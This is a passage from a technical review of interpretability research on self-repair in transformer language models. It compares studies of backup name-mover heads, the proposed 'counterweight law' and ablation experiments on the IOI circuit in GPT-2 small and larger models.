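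Of the 81 directions that the core could influence, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The researchers had picked directions whose weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsity, so the ratio is weak evidence about the models as a whole. At dose −1, overriding one counterweight in Gemma removed 31% of the right answer's remaining lead on true statements, while the same test on a counterweight in Llama removed 1.7%.

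The researchers fitted each line at doses +1, 0 and −1, then ran the models at +½ and −½. The lines explained 65 to 91% of the variation at these new doses, depending on the model. This is decent evidence against a component that stays inactive until the core's signal is nearly gone and then switches on. It is weaker evidence for a straight line, because the new doses lie between the old ones. Joining neighboring measurements predicted the new results with about a quarter of the error, by the researchers' measure, so the responses curve slightly, and they level off beyond dose −1. Each point is also an average over hundreds of statement pairs, and switches that flipped at a different dose for each pair could average out to a gentle slope.

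The weights give some independent support. Directions whose input weights align more closely with the core's output tend to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models. However, the alignment doesn't predict the slope's sign, so it cannot distinguish a counterweight from a relay.

Ahmad and colleagues then ran the experiment on IOI in GPT-2 small. They used name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core and swapped the two names between partner sentences. Seven of the ten circuit heads that the core could reach followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. Head 10.7 had the steepest slope, −0.89, seven times the next largest. The other negative head, 11.10, had a curved response that became nearly straight when the researchers dosed head 10.7 along with the core.

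The other two, 10.1 and 10.6, barely responded, although they are among the backup heads that behave most like name movers. That result depends on the reference used to measure contributions. With the reference used for the true/false task, all ten heads had reliable slopes, but the predictions at new doses were less accurate.

Another reason for caution about the backups is that the dose changes only what differs between the two sentences. If the name movers also write a general signal that some name has been copied, that signal is present at every dose, and the experiment could miss a head that responds to its absence.

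### One explanation or several

Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single clear explanation. Even for one head, the amount of repair varied greatly between tokens. It sometimes exceeded the head's direct effect, so ablating the head improved the prediction. For some heads, the direct effect had no clear relationship to how much ablation worsened the prediction.

Ahmad and colleagues reply that much of this noise could come from the ablations. Replacing the core's activation with any value v amounts to a dose of

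2(v − m)/(a − a′)

Zero ablation therefore gives a dose of 0 only if the midpoint is zero. Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average, but the dose can be large when a pair's two activations are close together, and it reached 5.1 in their data. Resample ablation on the true/false task tends to give a dose near +1 or −1, depending on whether the other text has the same answer. A component with a constant slope would then appear to repair erratically. This is a plausible source of noise, but Rushing and Nanda worked on ordinary text, where a sentence has no natural partner, so the formula doesn't directly apply to their results.

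LayerNorm is harder to fit into a single explanation because it is not a component with its own slope. Ahmad and colleagues calculate that renormalization explains at most 4.5% of the response in the three counterweights they checked, one each in Llama, Gemma and Qwen. This is compatible with the 30% estimate because they replaced one activation with another, which need not shorten the residual stream, whereas deleting a component usually does. They say that the 4.5% limit does not apply to deletion, and they keep the LayerNorm control for deletion experiments.

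The counterweight law is therefore most convincing as a common description of copy suppression and anti-erasure, in which a later component opposes an earlier one and opposes it less when the earlier one is ablated. The evidence that the law explains self-repair in general is weaker, because it comes mainly from one true/false task, measured at a single token, and the only other test was on the IOI circuit. Ahmad and colleagues also acknowledge that the law does not describe components that have a near-zero slope in the intact model and activate only under ablation, and that their results do not rule out such components.

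## What divides the two views: dormant heads, earlier heads and other models

The two 2026 papers both studied the backup heads in GPT-2 small and found that some of them contribute more when the name movers contribute less. The papers differ on what those heads were doing before the name movers' contribution fell. A head that stayed inactive until the name movers failed would break the counterweight law.

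### Switched on or already responding

When Gong and colleagues deleted the name movers, the eight backup heads' joint contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. If the intact model is dose +1 and the deletion is dose 0, both the counterweight law (with own = 1.68 and γ = −1.11) and a switch fit these results exactly. The two explanations differ only at doses between 0 and +1. At half dose, the counterweight law predicts about 1.13, while a switch that flips when the signal is nearly gone still predicts 0.57.

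This is only an illustration, because Gong and colleagues measured the heads' direct contribution to the answer, while Ahmad and colleagues measured how much of the right name's lead depends on each head. Deletion also may not correspond to dose 0.

Gong and colleagues' experiment with partly weakened name movers supplies measurements in between.

| Strength of the name movers | Size of the backups' output (intact = 1) | Average logit difference lost by ablating one backup |
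|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.000 | 0.047 |
| 75% | 1.038 | 0.062 |
| 50% | 1.077 | 0.076 |
| 25% | 1.114 | 0.090 |
| 0% | 1.150 | 0.104 |

Both columns rise in almost equal steps, as they would if the backup heads responded in proportion to the damage. Gong and colleagues call the response "graded" and interpret it as recruitment that grows with the damage. But the figures are averages over heads and prompts, so backup heads that simply switch on at different thresholds could produce the same table.

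The table is harder to reconcile with the word "dormant". The backups' output grows by only 15% after the deletion, so they were already writing nearly as much before it. In the intact model, their joint direct contribution is more than a fifth of the name movers' 2.52. Gong and colleagues also built a synthetic test with artificial backups. The effect of those backups rose about tenfold, from 0.04 to 0.42, whereas the real backups' direct contribution only tripled.

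Ahmad and colleagues report a separate slope for each of the ten heads that their IOI experiment could reach.

| Head | Role | Slope | Follows the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −0.886 | Yes |
| 11.2 | Backup | −0.127 | Yes |
| 10.2 | Backup | −0.084 | Yes |
| 11.6 | Backup, but not on the 2022 list | −0.058 | Yes |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.055 | Yes |
| 11.10 | Negative name mover | −0.035 | No, curved |
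| 11.9 | Backup | −0.018 | Yes |
| 10.10 | Backup | −0.018 | Yes |
| 10.6 | Backup | −0.012 | No, nearly flat |
| 10.1 | Backup | −0.004 | No, nearly flat |

Four of the eight original backups therefore follow the law and two barely respond. The experiment cannot reach the other two, 9.0 and 9.7.

Small differences decide whether some heads pass. Head 10.10 passes with a slope of −0.0175 and head 10.6 fails with −0.0120, a gap smaller than the standard error of either slope (about 0.007). When Ahmad and colleagues refitted the lines without the intact model's measurements, two of the reachable heads stopped passing, and head 8.10, which comes before the name movers and cannot respond to them, started to pass.

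Head 10.7's slope is also more than three times the size of the combined slope of the six original backups in the table. On IOI, the law is mainly a good description of copy suppression and is less reliable for some of the backups.

The papers conflict most directly over head 10.6. Gong and colleagues use it as their example of a dormant backup. Before they delete the name movers, it already gives 29% of its attention to the correct name, and its direct contribution rises from 0.07 to 0.21 after the deletion. That contribution hardly changes in Ahmad and colleagues' experiment.

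Both results could be right if head 10.6 responds to a general signal that some name has been copied, and deletion removes that signal but changing the dose does not. The experiments also differ in that Gong and colleagues deleted head 10.0 as well, and their measure includes changes in the LayerNorm scale, although rescaling could hardly triple one head's contribution.

One could test this by weakening only the part of the name movers' output that the two partner sentences share. If heads 10.1 and 10.6 then contribute more, they are responding to the loss of copying in general. Weakening that part in small steps, for one head and one prompt at a time, would show whether they respond gradually or abruptly.

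The term "counterweight" makes the disagreement look larger than it is, because it suggests a head that pushes against the right answer, as head 10.7 does. The definition requires only a negative slope, so a head that already helps, and helps more as the name movers weaken, also qualifies. Gong and colleagues observed this in the backups as a group. The remaining dispute is over whether each head's response is proportional and whether any head starts with no contribution.

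The weights provide some evidence that the connection exists in the intact model. Ahmad and colleagues found that a head had a steeper slope when the name movers' output weights aligned better with its query weights, which help determine where it attends. The rank correlation was 0.82 across the ten heads, while the weights for keys and values, the other two inputs to attention, showed no such correlation. A switch would also need a connection, so this result doesn't establish the shape of the response.

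Ordinary variation between sentences could help distinguish the two views. If a backup is a counterweight, it should do less when the name movers do more, provided one can control for anything else in the sentence that drives both. Gong and colleagues' co-activation ranking doesn't show the direction of this relationship because it used the absolute value of each correlation.

### Whether earlier heads have backups

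Nanda's question about the duplicate token, induction and S-inhibition heads is hard to answer with the usual measure of self-repair. The model computes its answer at the last word. Duplicate token and induction heads write at the second "John", so their output has no direct effect on the answer. S-inhibition heads write at the last word, but they affect the answer mainly through the name movers.

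Suppose that ablating an induction head would cost 2 logits if nothing compensated, and that a backup reduces the loss to 1. The head's direct effect is zero before and after, so the formula gives

self-repair = −1 − 0 = −1

This looks like breakage, although the backup has repaired half of the damage. Rushing and Nanda report anecdotally that previous token and induction heads are not self-repaired, but the same problem weakens that evidence. They describe their focus on direct effects as a strong limitation.

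Gong and colleagues avoided this problem in a control experiment by ablating the heads and measuring how much the logit difference fell. It was 2.57 in the intact model. Ablating the S-inhibition heads reduced it by 1.31, ablating the induction heads by 1.34, and ablating the name movers by 0.28. Ablating either of the first two classes therefore cut performance by about half, which answers, for those classes, the part of Nanda's question about damage.

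It is less clear whether anything compensates, because nobody knows how large the loss would have been without compensation. For the S-inhibition heads, a rough estimate is possible. Wang and colleagues measured a logit difference of 3.56 with the S-inhibition signal intact and −3.16 with it reversed, so with no signal one might expect a value near the midpoint, 0.2. Gong and colleagues' model kept a logit difference of about 1.26.

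That could be a sign of compensation. A simpler explanation is that the model may no longer detect which name was repeated but still favor the first name, which is always the correct one in Gong and colleagues' standard sentence. Repeating the ablation with the names in both orders would distinguish the two explanations.

Wang and colleagues' experiments suggest that the intact model has few alternative routes for the position signal. They replaced the outputs of the duplicate token and induction heads with outputs from sentences that had a different position signal. This lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as doing the same to the S-inhibition heads. If other components had supplied much of the signal, the drop should have been smaller. But the experiment replaced the signal with a wrong one rather than removing it, so a backup that responds only to a missing signal might have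 stayed inactive.

If heads outside the circuit backed up an entire earlier class, ablating that class in the completeness test should hurt the isolated circuit more than the full model. But removing single classes produced only small mismatches between the two. The large mismatches came from removing mixed sets of heads, so there may still be backups that matter only when several classes lose heads together.

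The most obvious candidates are the circuit's duplicate token and induction heads, which supply the same information by different routes. If each class covers for the other, ablating both should do much more damage than the sum of the losses from ablating each class alone. Gong and colleagues mapped interactions between pairs of circuit heads and report strong interactions between the name movers and their backups. Measuring pairs of heads is not enough to show what happens when an entire class is missing.

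Gong and colleagues also tried conditional co-ablation on earlier heads. They removed one class at a time and used the freezing test on each remaining head to measure its share of the repair. They compared these shares with the co-ablation scores, using three prompt forms for each of four classes.

| Class removed | Behavior tested | Mean rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | IOI | 0.204 |
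| Induction | Predicting repeated random tokens | 0.193 |
| S-inhibition | IOI | 0.066 |
| Duplicate token | Predicting repeated random tokens | 0.030 |

The correlation is weak evidence that earlier heads have backups. It was positive in 11 of the 12 cases, but the mean was only 0.123 (95% interval 0.047 to 0.201). Only the three S-inhibition cases test earlier heads on IOI, and their mean is 0.066.

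A rank correlation also doesn't measure how much repair took place. The name movers score only 0.204 despite having well-documented backups, so a low score doesn't rule out backups, but the similar score for induction heads is compatible with very little repair. The total amount recovered after each class is removed would be much more informative, and researchers could measure it by freezing all the later heads together in the freezing experiment.

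If earlier heads have backups, those backups are probably not the eight backup name movers. With the induction heads removed, conditional co-ablation ranked the backup name movers below other heads more often than above them (ROC-AUC 0.36). With the S-inhibition heads removed, it scored 0.69, well below the 0.94 it reached with the name movers removed.

### Ordinary text and other models

Rushing and Nanda provide the broadest evidence on whether there is a general pattern. They ran Pythia-1B on a million tokens from the Pile, its training dataset, and ablated each attention head separately by replacing its output with the one it produces on unrelated text. They then compared each head's average direct effect on the logit of the correct next token with the average change in that logit after ablation. For many heads, the logit fell by less than the direct effect, even in the last layer, where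 no later head or MLP could respond.

They also found self-repair in other Pythia models, GPT-2 Small and Medium, and Llama-7B. Because a head tends to matter on only a few tokens, they examined the 2% of tokens on which each head had its largest direct effect. Many heads in later layers showed repair, usually partial.

The averages hide wide variation between tokens. Rushing and Nanda illustrate this with a few hand-picked heads from Pythia-410M, which don't show how common each pattern is. But the examples are enough to disprove a simple rule such as "later layers restore 70% of every late head's effect".

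This shows that self-repair is general, but backup heads may not be, because the survey counts any later change that restores the logit as self-repair, including changes from LayerNorm and anti-erasure. The survey also doesn't show that repair is confined to late heads, since it measures only direct effects.

Gong and colleagues tested eight models outside the GPT-2 family, from Pythia-160M to Llama-3.1-8B, on predicting the next token in a random sequence that had already appeared once. In each model, they removed the four strongest induction heads and ten other heads that conditional co-ablation had selected. They compared the damage with that from removing the same four induction heads and ten others chosen at random.

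The selected heads did more damage in all eight models, from 1.9 times as much in Pythia-160M to 22 times in Qwen2.5-7B. The ratio averaged 6.7 across model families, or 3.6 without Qwen.

This shows that the method finds heads that matter for the task, but not that they are backups. The comparison uses total damage, which includes whatever the ten heads were already contributing. Evidence of backup would have to show that the heads became more important after the first four were removed. AtP* GradDrop, which uses only the intact model, did slightly better than conditional co-ablation on average, at 6.9. In GPT-Neo-1.3B, ranking heads by their individual ablation effects produced a ratio of 8.8, compared with 4.6 for conditional co-ablation. Taking the next-strongest induction heads did more damage than conditional co-ablation in three of the eight models.

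Gupta and colleagues' experiments on GPT-2 XL and Pythia are closer to a replication of the original finding, since they used the IOI task and traced the repair to particular heads. Wang and colleagues' preliminary results for GPT-2 Medium are less clear-cut. They found a small group of heads that directly affect the answer, but some of these heads don't attend to either name.

Counterweights also occur in models other than GPT-2 small. Ahmad and colleagues found the same response in the base versions of their four larger models, so instruction tuning did not create it. But those experiments used the true/false task and do not show whether the models have backup name movers.

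None of these ablation experiments uses a model released after 2024. Garg and Beck (2026) study newer models, including Gemma 4 31B, in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, but they damage the prompts and leave those models intact. They found that models often answer correctly when words are missing or misspelled, which they describe as related to self-repair but distinct from it. In a small transformer they trained on number sequences, removing all eight heads from any one layer left accuracy nearly unchanged on average. They did not test whether other heads changed their output in response.

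Nanda proposed the small GPT-Neo model as a test of dropout, but the evidence on it is only second-hand. In *Understand IOI in GPT-Neo*, an online discussion, a commenter recalls Arthur Conmy, one of Wang's co-authors, mentioning that GPT-Neo seems to have some backup heads. According to another comment, such heads may have other main functions and happen to be useful for the task. That would fit the side-effect view, but the discussion includes no measurements.

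*Circuits in the wild*, a tabular version of Nanda's problem list, also proposes looking for the IOI circuit in Stanford's Mistral models, which are retrained copies of GPT-2. None of the studies discussed here reports that experiment or a knockout of name movers in the small GPT-Neo. The retrained copies would be a cleaner comparison, because GPT-Neo appears to solve the task differently. Finding backup heads in every copy would show that training GPT-2 regularly produces them, but if only some copies had them, the eight reported in 2022 might owe a good deal to chance.
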